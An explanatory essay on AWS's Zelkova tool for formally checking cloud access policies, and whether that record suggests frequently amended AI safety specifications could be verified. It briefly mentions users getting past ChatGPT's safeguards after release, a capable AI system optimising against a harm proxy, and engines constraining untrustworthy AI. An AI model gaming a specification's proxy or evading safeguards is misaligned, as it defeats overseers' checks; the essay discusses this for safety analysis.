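# Checking constantly changing cloud access policies, and what it shows about amending AI safety specifications

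## Cloud access policies and why they are compared with AI safety specifications

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out storage, computing power and other services over the internet. Customers control who can use their resources by writing access policies, which are sets of allow and deny statements that determine which requests AWS grants. They edit these policies constantly, and a mistake can expose private data to the whole internet. AWS therefore built Zelkova, a tool that translates access policies into logical formulas and answers questions about every possible request.

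Some AI safety researchers want AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of good behaviour. Such a proof needs a safety specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do or bring about. If many parties have a say in the specification, they will probably want to change it often. AWS's experience suggests that formal checking can work even when rules change often. Whether this is also true for AI safety specifications depends on how closely they resemble access policies.

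### The parts of an access policy

Each statement in a policy has an effect (allow or deny), a principal (who is asking), an action (what they want to do) and a resource (what they want to do it to). It may also have conditions, such as the network from which the request must come. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, the 2018 paper that describes Zelkova, give the example of a university course with its files in a folder named cs240. One policy for that folder has two statements:

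| Effect | Principal | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | anyone | read | every file in cs240 | none |
| Deny | students | read | the answer sheet in cs240 | none |

A student who requests the exam gets it, because the request matches only the allow statement. A student's request for the answers matches both statements, and AWS denies it because a deny statement overrides an allow statement. A teaching assistant can read the answers but cannot delete the exam, because neither statement mentions deletion and AWS denies any request that no statement allows. The order of the statements doesn't matter.

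AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* defines an explicit deny as a refusal that comes from a deny statement, and an implicit deny as the default refusal when no statement applies. Adding an allow statement that covers the request ends an implicit deny, but an explicit deny remains in force, however many allow statements are added, until somebody edits or removes the deny statement. The one exception AWS lists to default refusal is an account's root user, who has full access.

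The enforcement engine is the program that applies these rules. It takes the current policies and a single request, and returns allow, explicit deny or implicit deny. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) reports that the engine handles over a billion calls a second, across more than 200 AWS services. Several policies often apply to one request. For example, *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a user in one customer's account requests a file in another's, both accounts have to grant access.

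The engine enforces whatever policy a customer writes, even a mistaken one. AWS spent four years rebuilding it in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving code correct, and among other things the team proved that a deny overrides an allow for every policy and every request. Because the proof covers all policies, it still holds after a customer edits one, but for the same reason it doesn't help a customer who has written the wrong policy.

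### Why testing requests is not enough

The course policy is a bad one because "anyone" includes people with no connection to the university. A stranger can read the exam, the answers and anything else in the folder, such as a class roster. Somebody testing the policy could miss this, because they would probably try the obvious requests, in which a student asks for the exam, a student asks for the answers and an assistant asks for the answers. All three come out as intended. Adding a condition to the allow statement that requests must come from the university's own network would close the gap.

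More testing does not help much, because there are too many possible requests. There are about 2 × 10^28 file names of twenty lower-case letters alone, and an engine that handled a billion requests a second would need some 600 billion years to try each one once. Backes and colleagues report that customers who tried to list all possible requests quickly found it intractable. Other customers wrote scripts that search the text of a policy for dangerous patterns, such as a wildcard in the wrong place. These scripts are fast, but they can miss things. The same paper gives two policies for a message queue that both let anyone send a message if it comes from one named source. In one of them, a prefix on the condition makes it hold even when the request names no source, so the queue is open to anyone. A script that looked for a condition on the source would pass both policies.

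Such a script is unsound. A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails. A sound check may still raise false alarms or finish without an answer.

Zelkova uses SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. An SMT solver is a program that takes a formula with unknowns in it, over strings, numbers, bits and similar data, and decides whether any values of the unknowns make the formula true. For the course policy, the unknowns are the parts of a request, and the formula describes a request that the policy allows and that comes from outside the university. If the solver finds such values, they give a counterexample, a specific request that shows the leak. If it proves that there are none, the policy allows no requests from outside the university, and nobody has to test requests to find that out. The storage service Amazon S3 uses Zelkova to check each customer's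 policy and warns the customer if outsiders can read or write the data, according to *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer.

The guarantee has limits. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, notes in AWS's *An unexpected discovery* that any such proof assumes that underlying parts, such as compilers and processors, work correctly. Zelkova's answers also depend on its formulas matching what the engine does.

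A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer. Many questions about computer programs are not decidable. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Cook gives the classic example that no tool can take any program, always stop, and always answer correctly whether that program will ever finish. Anyone who builds such a tool has to give something up, and Cook accepted that his would sometimes return no answer. Access policies are easier to check because the AWS policy language has no loops, and the questions Zelkova is used to answer stay within a decidable kind of string matching. A decidable question can still take too long to answer.

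### Safety specifications that many parties agree on

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for AI systems that carry a quantitative guarantee of safety. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The paper's case against relying on tests is much the same as the case for Zelkova, since testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Its example is ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

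They write that the standard of acceptable risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation". They count it as an advantage that regulators and the public could read and challenge a specification. They also hope that parties with little trust in one another could each check the same proof, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties.

A specification with so many owners would probably need amending often, as new parties joined, existing ones changed their minds, and use revealed cases that nobody had considered. A measurable stand-in for "harm" might work well until a capable system started optimising against it, a failure that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn of. Misunderstandings could also make amendments necessary. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook says that getting groups to agree on rules,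 and on what the rules mean, is one of the biggest challenges in the field. Contradictions can go unnoticed until somebody tries to reach consensus, as Cook saw at Amazon when staff tried to define exactly what AWS's own access policies meant. Since one company had this trouble with its own policy language, a text negotiated between governments, developers and the public is unlikely to be right first time.

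Dalrymple and colleagues present it as an advantage of their framework that the cost of verification should fall over time. They expect that once people have found satisfactory specifications and built the tools, they can reuse both to verify each new AI system. That assumes the specifications stay the same while the systems change. If the specifications keep changing too, at least part of the verification has to be redone after every amendment. A pessimist might conclude that the parties must choose between rules they can revise and rules they can prove things about.

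### The argument from precedent

The cloud case is a reply to that pessimist. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AWS customers constantly amend access policies, which are formal rules that an engine enforces.
2. Solvers check those policies as they change. AWS Config, a service that audits customers' settings, triggers a Zelkova check whenever somebody changes the policy on a resource, and across all AWS services the load had reached a billion solver queries a day by 2022.
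3. Each completed check covers every possible request, so an amended policy can have the same kind of assurance as the one it replaces.
4. Frequent amendment therefore need not end formal assurance.

One working case is enough to show that constant change does not always prevent formal checking. It does not show that people could amend and recheck an AI safety specification in the same way. How far the argument extends depends on two further questions.

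AWS has formal assurance for both its policy engine and its customers' policies, but the engine required far more effort. It took four years, with about a third of the effort going into specification, proofs and code. A policy check usually takes a fraction of a second and needs no specialist when it runs. Since SMT solvers handle much of the reasoning in both cases, a large part of the difference must come from the engine being a general program, while a policy is a short text in a language that leaves out most of what programs can do. If so, rules for AI can be checked as quickly only if the people writing them accept a similarly restricted language.

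The other question is whether rules for AI can be written within that restriction. A cap on the refunds that a customer-service agent may issue fits easily. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives two rules that do not fit: "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". What counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. Specifications about effects in the wider world are even harder.

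### What gets amended in the cloud case

Whether an access policy counts as a "specification" also depends on the tool. For the engine it does, since the policy sets which behaviour to permit. For Zelkova, the policy is what is checked, and the standard is a separate limit. In the university example, Backes and colleagues imagine an administrator and a security lead who agree that people may read files in the department's storage only from the university's network. This limit is a ceiling, the most that any policy may allow. (A floor is the least that a policy must allow.) Course staff might rewrite their policy every week as files and assistants come and go, but the ceiling can stay the same for years, and every rewrite has to stay within it.

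So the constant amendment happens mostly in the lower layer. Limits sometimes change too, and people can also check those changes. Barnett and colleagues describe a tool inside Amazon for organisation-wide policies, which cap the permissions that any member of an organisation can receive. Before a new cap takes effect, the tool checks that it opens no access that should never exist and blocks none that applications need. Somebody still had to decide which accesses fall into each category, because a solver can compare a policy with a standard but cannot determine whether the standard is right.

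An AI safety specification could belong to either layer. The cloud comparison fits well if the specification is a detailed set of rules about what an agent may do, under a few settled limits. It is weaker if the specification is the top-level statement of what counts as acceptable, because cloud customers try not to change that layer.

AWS also proves nothing about the people who send requests. The engine refuses any request the policy does not allow, no matter who sends it. This would work as well on an untrustworthy AI system as on an untrustworthy stranger, but only for actions that pass through the engine.

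### Who has made the comparison

AWS staff have published part of this comparison. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan call the use of these techniques on AI agents "a natural extension" of the company's work on access policies. They discuss permission to use tools, which is controlled by a gateway that blocks every call no policy allows. Developers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed so that solvers could analyse it. Cook makes a similar case in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, presenting a decade of proof at AWS as the model for agents that act on their own. AWS sells AgentCore, so its staff have a reason to be enthusiastic. A 2026 research paper, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describes a system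 that turns written instructions for agents into Cedar policies, which an external engine then enforces.

Cook comes closest to discussing amendment, telling Software Engineering Daily that people who dislike the formula defining an agent's safe range can change it and replay the agent's past actions to see what would have happened. This is useful, but a replay tests the new formula only on what the agent has already done, whereas Zelkova's check covers every possible request.

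None of these works extends the argument from tool permissions to safety specifications that many parties agree on and keep amending, and no published version of that argument has been found. The two fields do share people. Clark Barrett, for example, co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the paper on CVC4, a solver that Zelkova uses. But the claim that AWS's record bears on amending AI safety specifications is an inference. AWS's papers on Zelkova are about cloud security, so they support only the cloud half of the comparison.

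## Translating a policy into a formula a solver can decide

Zelkova turns an access policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy grants. Backes and colleagues describe the translation in three layers: the whole policy, each statement and each condition. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies".

### From policy to formula

Take a policy with allow statements A1, A2 and so on, and deny statements D1, D2 and so on. Its formula is:

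```
(A1 ∨ A2 ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D1 ∨ D2 ∨ …)
```

The left half is false when no allow statement matches, so the request is refused by default. The right half is false when any deny statement matches, so a deny overrides an allow.

Each statement becomes a formula about the principal p, the action a and the resource r of a request:

```
(p = p1 ∨ p = p2 ∨ …) ∧ (a = a1 ∨ a = a2 ∨ …) ∧ (r = r1 ∨ r = r2 ∨ …) ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ …
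```

The request has to match one entry in each of the three lists and also meet every condition C1, C2 and so on.

Each condition tests a named fact about the request, and AWS calls the name a condition key. For a key k with permitted values v1, v2 and so on, the formula is:

```
kExists ∧ (test(k, v1) ∨ test(k, v2) ∨ …)
```

The variable kExists is true if the request includes the key k. Many requests lack some keys, and this formula is false for a request that lacks k. The policy language also has operators ending in "IfExists", which test the value only when there is one. Zelkova translates these as kExists ⇒ test(k, v), which is true when the key is missing.

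Suppose the university repairs its course policy. Anyone may now read the cs240 files, but only over an encrypted connection from the campus or library network, and students still may not read the answers. The translation is:

```
A1 = (a = "read") ∧ (r matches "cs240/*")
     ∧ netExists ∧ (net = "campus" ∨ net = "library")
     ∧ encExists ∧ (enc = true)
D1 = (p = "students") ∧ (a = "read") ∧ (r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

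policy = A1 ∧ ¬D1
```

A1 has no term for the principal because any principal will do. To find out whether anyone can read a file from outside the two networks, Zelkova can give a solver the policy formula together with this one:

```
¬(netExists ∧ (net = "campus" ∨ net = "library"))
```

This contradicts the second line of A1, so no values make both formulas true, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the policy allows no access from outside. In the original policy, A1 had only its first line, so the combination has solutions, such as one where a stranger reads cs240/ClassRoster.pdf in a request that specifies no network.

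When several policies apply to one request, it is not enough to join their formulas with ∧. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that requests a file from account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on to get its permissions.) The file's policy grants access to account 111 but does not mention Ace, and Ace's own policy allows the request. AWS grants it, because an account can pass on to its users and roles the access it has received. A formula that tested the file's policy against the name "Ace" alone would wrongly predict a refusal. Their model tests that policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account:

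```
own(Ace) ∧ (file(Ace) ∨ file(111))
```

### Strings, addresses and numbers

Most of the translation involves matching strings, because principals, actions and resources are all strings. Policies may contain two wildcards, `*` for any number of characters, including none, and `?` for exactly one. For patterns with one or two `*` wildcards, Zelkova tests whether a string starts with, ends with or contains some fixed text, which solvers can check quickly. For more complicated patterns it uses regular expressions, a standard notation for string patterns in which `.` means any one character and `.*` means any number of characters.

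| Pattern in the policy | Test on the string x |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | x starts with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | x starts with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| `cs???/Exam*` | x matches the regular expression `cs.../Exam.*` |
| `a*b*c*d` | x matches the regular expression `a.*b.*c.*d` |

The exception for "abc" is needed because that string starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but has only one b, and the pattern requires two. The same overlap can occur in ordinary file names. For example, labs/notes starts with "labs/" and ends with "/notes", but it does not match `labs/*/notes` because it has only one slash. If the translation missed such overlaps, the formula would describe a slightly different policy from the one AWS enforces, and a proof based on the formula could be wrong about the actual policy.

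The pattern `a*b*c*d` needs a regular expression because simple prefix, substring and suffix tests don't check the order of b and c. The string "acbd" starts with a, contains b and c, and ends with d, so it passes those tests, but it doesn't match the pattern because its b comes after its c.

A smaller complication is that some operators are case-sensitive and others aren't. If a policy applies only case-insensitive operators to a key, Zelkova converts the values to lower case. If it applies both kinds to the same key, lowercasing would break the case-sensitive test, so Zelkova instead writes the case-insensitive test as a regular expression that accepts either case of each letter, such as `[eE][xX][aA][mM]` for "exam".

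Network addresses need different treatment. An address in the older IP format, IPv4, is a string of 32 bits, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. A policy can specify a range by giving one address and the number of leading bits that all addresses in the range share with it. For example, 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first three numbers, or 24 bits, are 11.22.33, and 11.22.0.0/16 contains every address whose first two are 11.22.

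Zelkova treats the address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and sets the bits that don't count to zero before it compares. The operation & does this by keeping only the bits that are 1 in a second number, called a mask. In hexadecimal, where two digits stand for each of the four numbers, 11.22.33.0 is 0B162100. The two conditions become:

```
C24 = ipExists ∧ (ip & FFFFFF00) = 0B162100
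C16 = ipExists ∧ (ip & FFFF0000) = 0B160000
```

To check whether every request that meets C24 also meets C16, the solver searches for an address that makes C24 true and C16 false. No such address exists, because C24 fixes the first three parts of the address as 0B, 16 and 21, and C16 requires only that the first two be 0B and 16. So C24 ⇒ C16 holds. The reverse does not hold, since 11.22.44.5 meets C16 but not C24. A customer who changes the /16 range to the /24 range in an allow statement therefore cuts access from 65,536 addresses to 256 without adding any.

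Numbers are the easiest case, because the policy language lets customers compare whole numbers but has no arithmetic and no way to take the length of a string.

### Hard in theory, usually fast in practice

The wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and the known methods for solving one can take exponential time.

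A program can easily handle a single pattern by turning it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time, moves between a limited number of states and ends in an accepting state if the string matches. This gets harder when one string has to satisfy many patterns, because the program must follow all the automata at once. Ten automata with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations of states. Berzish, Day and colleagues (2021), in *String Theories involving Regular Membership Predicates*, note that the combined automaton for one unknown string may be exponentially large. They avoid building it by stepping through the separate automata side by side, which saves memory, but the search may still have to visit a huge number of combinations.

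A cleverer search is unlikely to help in every case, because patterns with wildcards can describe computations. A very long file name could record a program's run by listing the contents of its memory after every step. An allow statement could accept only names that begin with the correct starting memory and contain a mark for success. Deny statements could reject any name that contains a mistake in the record. The pattern `*x?????y*`, for example, matches any name in which a y comes six characters after an x. With the right number of question marks, such a pattern matches any record in which a memory cell changed wrongly from one step to the next. The policy then grants some request only if the program succeeds. So a solver that was fast on every policy could also quickly predict the outcome of any program that runs in a limited amount of memory, which nobody knows how to do.

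Nobody writes access policies like this one, though. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly selected policy questions in 2018, and 99% took less than 160 milliseconds, including reading and translating the policies. They explain the speed by noting that, in their experience, when a question has no solution, the simple constraints already contradict each other. If a request would have to be both a read and a write, for example, the solver can stop before reaching the difficult patterns. Barnett and colleagues report similar speeds in 2025 for questions about several policies at once, with a median of 182 milliseconds and 99% of a million requests finished within 349 milliseconds.

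Zelkova handled up to tens of millions of questions a day in 2018. At ten million a day, the remaining 1% would have been 100,000 questions that each took longer than 160 milliseconds.

Another company's tool gives some idea of how long the slow checks can take. Stedi, which stores and processes customers' data on AWS, wanted to prove that its own employees could not access that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a tool modelled on Zelkova, but with only one solver, Microsoft's Z3, and with regular expressions for every wildcard. On a thousand randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% less than 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. The paper also reports other cases that took a minute or more. Adding wildcards made run times vary more.

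These times can't be compared directly with AWS's, because random policies differ from the ones people write and Stedi measured only the solving step. But they show that slow cases can turn up without anyone looking for them. Someone who wanted to stall a check could presumably write slower policies on purpose, which would matter if the parties amending a set of rules didn't trust one another.

### Several solvers at once

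AWS reduces the number of slow cases by running several solvers on each question in parallel and using the first answer. In 2018 it used Z3, CVC4, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote.

AWS added Z3Automata because Z3 and CVC4 sometimes fail on questions that involve only patterns. Both are designed to solve equations between strings with unknown parts, a more general problem, which can make them worse at the narrower one. Backes and colleagues report that neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such string exists, because any string that matches the first pattern begins with "ab", and the wildcard after the "a" in the second pattern can also match that extra "b". Z3Automata converts the patterns to automata, combines them and looks for a string that leads to an accepting state. Given enough time and memory, this always produces the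 right answer.

To compare the solvers, Backes and colleagues took a million checks for which a satisfying request existed and a million for which none did, and counted how often each solver finished first:

| Result of the check | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Such a request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3 answered first about 96% of the time. Z3Automata answered first on only 525 of two million questions, all of them ones where a request existed. To find a request, a solver has to satisfy every constraint, including the awkward patterns, but it can show that none exists by finding a contradiction among the simple constraints. Without Z3Automata, many of those 525 questions would have gone unanswered, because the other solvers would never have finished. If the sample was typical, Z3Automata would answer first on about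 2,600 questions a day at ten million checks a day.

The set of solvers has changed since then. Barnett and colleagues list Z3, CVC4, its successor CVC5, and a newer solver called NFA2SAT. They don't list Z3Automata, which NFA2SAT may have replaced, since both are based on automata. Amazon reports in *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* that CVC5 receives about a billion calls a day across AWS. That total includes uses other than access policies, and it counts every call, even when another solver in a portfolio like Zelkova's answers first.

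Lotz, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Solving String Constraints Using SAT*, explain how NFA2SAT works. It reduces a question about strings to a question about true-or-false variables, which a SAT solver can answer. (SAT solvers are older and simpler relatives of SMT solvers.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace each test on a string with a true-or-false variable, and keep a record of what the variable stands for.
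2. Shrink the alphabet. The standard one has 196,608 characters, but it is enough to keep those that appear in the formula and add one spare character for each unknown string.
3. Set a small maximum length for each unknown string. Use further true-or-false variables to describe which character is in each position and which states the automata can reach, and give the result to the SAT solver.
4. If there is no solution, raise the limits on the strings involved in the contradiction and try again. Stop when the limits reach a calculated length beyond which longer strings cannot help.

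They tested the solvers on 29,599 problems from a public collection, with a limit of 20 minutes for each problem. Z3 alone took about 79 hours. Z3 and NFA2SAT together took about 8 hours and ran out of time on only 20 problems. The gain comes largely from the 185 problems on which Z3 alone ran out of time. Those problems account for about 62 of its 79 hours, and NFA2SAT could solve most of them. The two solvers work well together because NFA2SAT tends to be faster when a solution exists and Z3 when none does.

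### Whether simpler checks would do

A script that searches policies for suspicious text costs far less than all this. The best example in the 2018 paper of what such a script can miss is the pair of message queue policies that both seem to admit only one source. One uses an ordinary condition, and the other puts the prefix "ForAllValues" in front of it. Their translations are:

```
ordinary:      srcExists ∧ (src = "mytopic")
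ForAllValues:  srcExists ⇒ (src = "mytopic")
```

ForAllValues requires every value the request supplies for the key to be on the list. If the request supplies no value, the condition holds because no value violates it.

| The request | Ordinary condition | With ForAllValues |
|---|---|---|
| names mytopic as its source | granted | granted |
| names another source | refused | refused |
| names no source | refused | granted |

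Zelkova's built-in check for public access detects the difference in the last row. It marks the first policy as closed and the second as open to the world.

Not everyone thinks such cases justify a solver. In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik, who had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova, still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools while being realistic about their value.

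There are good reasons to hold this view. The ForAllValues trap is easy to detect once somebody knows about it. AWS publishes fixed checks for policies, and one of them warns about ForAllValues on any key that can have only one value. A script can apply that rule without proving anything. The solver results also give Kaushik some support, since a less powerful tool might answer most of the questions people ask if nearly all of them depend on simple constraints.

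These constraints are simple as string problems, but it is hard for a script to work out how the statements in a policy combine. In a post on public access to storage, AWS describes a policy with one statement that allows everybody and another that denies everybody outside a particular organisation. A rule that looked for "allow everybody" would raise a false alarm, since only members of that organisation get in. Somebody could add an exception for policies with a deny statement, but then the rule would pass a policy whose deny statement covers the wrong files. The ForAllValues warning can also be a false alarm, because a separate statement in the policy may deny requests with no source. Zelkova needs no special rules for these cases because its formula includes every statement in the policy.

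Others in cloud security have copied the approach. At the same conference, Mohit Gupta and Nick Jones of WithSecure Labs released IAMSpy, an open-source tool based on Zelkova's ideas (Datadog Security Labs, 2022). Jeon and colleagues expected only three roles outside a customer's control to have any of the access they were checking for, but with Stedi's tool they found a fourth that could read any stored file. This does not settle the argument, because an ordinary test request to read a file would also have exposed that role.

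A count of the real policies on which a solver and a good set of text rules disagree would settle the question, but Backes and colleagues don't give one. Kaushik may well be right about an organisation that has few policies, writes them from standard templates and rarely changes them. The case for a solver is stronger where many people keep editing the same rules, since they will produce combinations of statements that no list of known mistakes includes.

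Kaushik also argued that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad specifications hard to write. Faster solvers would not help with that. If the university forgets that its library has a separate network, Zelkova can prove that every file is restricted to the campus network, and people in the library will still be locked out.

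## Checking a change against the old policy and against fixed limits

Zelkova checks a policy by comparing it with a second policy. Comparing an amended policy with the version now in force shows whether the amendment opens any new access, while comparing it with a policy that sets a fixed limit shows whether it stays within that limit. The solver does the same kind of work for both comparisons.

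### Comparing the new version with the old

A policy X is at most as permissive as a policy Y if Y allows every request that X allows, which means the formula X ⇒ Y holds for every request. A solver tests this by searching for a request that makes X ∧ ¬Y true. Any such request is a counterexample, and if none exists, X ⇒ Y holds.

A single test cannot tell whether X allows less than Y or exactly the same, so a full comparison needs a test in each direction. For an old policy and a proposed new one, there are four possible outcomes:

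| Does new ⇒ old hold? | Does old ⇒ new hold? | The new policy is |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | less permissive |
| no | yes | more permissive |
| yes | yes | equivalent |
| no | no | incomparable |

Backes and colleagues compare two policies for the cs240 folder. Policy X names each file: students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Policy Y is the flawed course policy, which lets anyone read anything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Suppose the course starts with X, and a lecturer who is tired of adding files one by one replaces it with Y. The formulas are:

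```
X = (p = "students" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf")
    ∨ (p = "tas" ∧ a = "read"
       ∧ (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"))

Y = (a = "read" ∧ r matches "cs240/*")
    ∧ ¬(p = "students" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
```

With three kinds of people, three files and one action, there are nine requests. The table shows which policies allow each one:

| Who wants to read | Exam | Answers | Class roster |
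|---|---|---|---|
| Student | X and Y | neither | only Y |
| Teaching assistant | X and Y | X and Y | only Y |
| Anyone else | only Y | only Y | only Y |

X allows three of the nine requests and Y allows eight. The amendment adds these five:

- a student reads the class roster
- a teaching assistant reads the class roster
- an outsider reads the exam
- an outsider reads the answers
- an outsider reads the class roster

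X ⇒ Y holds. Everything X allows is a read of a file in the folder, and the only such read that Y refuses is a student's request for the answers, which X refuses too. Y ⇒ X fails, and any of the five new requests proves it. The solver might return this one:

```
p = "visitor", a = "read", r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
```

So Y is more permissive than X. The same reasoning works for a folder with any number of files.

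One counterexample proves that the change allows new access, but it doesn't show how much. The lecturer may have wanted teaching assistants to see the roster. If the solver happened to return a teaching assistant's request for the roster, the lecturer could approve the change without learning that outsiders can now read the answers. To find other newly allowed requests, somebody would have to exclude the first one and run the solver again.

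Counting is another way to judge the size of a change. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far two policies differ by counting the requests that only the first allows and those that only the second allows. For X and Y in the small example, the counts are zero and five. Counts can help tell a small mistake from a large one, but they give every request the same weight, so an outsider reading the answers counts the same as an assistant reading the roster.

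The other two outcomes also come up in ordinary editing. Somebody who merges two statements into one hopes for "equivalent", which proves that the new version allows exactly the same requests as the old one. Replacing last year's exam with this year's gives "incomparable", because each version allows a request that the other refuses. That isn't an error, but somebody should review both the access the change adds and the access it removes.

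### Limits written as policies

Comparing a policy with the old version doesn't help much if the old version was wrong. Suppose the university discovers the leak and goes back from Y to X. X is less permissive than Y, so a check for new access passes. But X has no condition on the network, so a student can still read the exam from anywhere. This breaks the rule that people may read files only from the university's network, and only checking X against the rule itself will reveal this.

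Zelkova's users write such a rule as an ordinary policy that allows everything they are prepared to tolerate. If the university's network consists of the campus and library networks, the ceiling is:

```
ceiling = (a = "read" ∧ netExists ∧ (net = "campus" ∨ net = "library"))
          ∨ (a ≠ "read")
```

The second line allows every action other than reading, because the rule is only about reading. Without that line, the ceiling would not allow uploads, and any policy that let a lecturer upload an exam would fail the check.

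A policy respects the ceiling if the ceiling allows every request that the policy allows (policy ⇒ ceiling). X fails because, for example, it allows a student to read the exam from home. The repaired course policy, which requires an encrypted connection from one of the two networks, passes.

For a floor, the implication runs the other way. Backes and colleagues give the example of a rule that a particular user must be able to perform a specific action. Suppose the university wants assistants to be able to read the answers in the library:

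```
floor = (p = "tas") ∧ (a = "read") ∧ (r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
        ∧ netExists ∧ (net = "library")
```

Here floor ⇒ policy has to hold. The repaired policy fails because it refuses an assistant in the library on an unencrypted connection. Either the policy is too strict or the floor lacks a condition, and the solver cannot determine which. If the university adds an encryption condition to the floor, the check passes.

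It is risky to use only one kind of limit. A policy that refuses every request satisfies every ceiling, and a policy that allows every request satisfies every floor. With both, the policy has to fit in between:

```
floor ⇒ policy ⇒ ceiling
```

People can also compare the two limits before anyone writes a policy. If floor ⇒ ceiling fails, no policy can satisfy both. For example, a floor that let assistants read the answers from home would conflict with the network ceiling, and the solver would return a request from home as the counterexample. This could help people catch conflicts early when the floor and the ceiling have different authors.

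Because the limits are policies, users don't need to learn a second language to write them. But they can only set limits that the policy language can express.

### Checking organisation-wide changes from both sides

Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that uses both a ceiling and a floor. The tool is for service control policies, AWS's organisation-wide caps, and a change to one of these policies can affect everyone in a large part of the organisation.

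A cap grants nothing by itself. People and programs get access only if the cap permits it and another policy grants it. The tool therefore analyses the proposed cap together with their own policies. In simplified form, write `never` for the requests that nobody should be able to make and `needed` for those that applications depend on. Neither of these formulas may have a solution:

```
cap ∧ own ∧ never
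needed ∧ ¬(cap ∧ own)
```

Suppose a security team proposes a cap that forbids anyone from deleting stored files. It is less permissive than the old cap, so it would pass a check for new access. But a nightly program has to delete expired customer records. The program's request to delete a record is then a solution to the second formula, so the team can add an exception before the program stops working.

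Other teams at Amazon use the same analysis to check only one side. A service that sets up resources in customers' accounts first checks that the customer's policies allow every action it needs. A security tool looks for everyone who can access sensitive data, such as payment and health records. The analysis service handles about two million requests a week. Barnett and colleagues don't report how many bad changes to caps it has stopped, so it is hard to say how much the two-sided check achieves in practice.

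### The checks AWS sells to customers

AWS also offers checks to its customers through IAM Access Analyzer, a service for reviewing permissions. (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management, the AWS system that controls access.) Customers can run three kinds of check on a policy before it takes effect, for a fee each time:

| Check | What the customer supplies | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| New access | the new policy and a reference policy, such as the old version | the new policy allows nothing that the reference refuses |
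| Access not granted | a policy and a list of actions, resources or both | the policy allows none of the listed access |
| Public access | a policy and a type of resource, chosen from a list of 26 | the policy doesn't open that type of resource to the public |

The first two checks date from 2023, and AWS (2024) added the third. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, all three use Zelkova, and a check fails if the solvers cannot reach an answer. A pass therefore gives strong assurance that the policy doesn't grant the access in question, while a failure means only that it might.

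AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example of the first check. The old policy lets users start and stop a server if its owner label matches their user name. The new version lists the same two actions but leaves out the condition. The check fails because users could stop one another's servers.

A customer can also use a ceiling as the reference policy. The samples that AWS publishes usually allow everything and then deny the access that worries the customer, such as permission to change the policy on a sensitive storage folder. Such a policy is much shorter than a list of everything acceptable, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, AWS warns against a reference policy that denies every storage action on the sensitive folder. Some storage actions, such as listing all of a customer's top-level folders, don't apply to any particular folder, but the checks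 don't account for this. If a new policy allows such an action on all resources, its formula also covers that action on the sensitive folder, so the check fails because of a request that nobody could make. Such cases lend some support to Kaushik's complaint that broad specifications are hard to write as comparisons.

The checks also use only the text of the policies. That text doesn't show whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, so the checks can't compare conditions that depend on membership.

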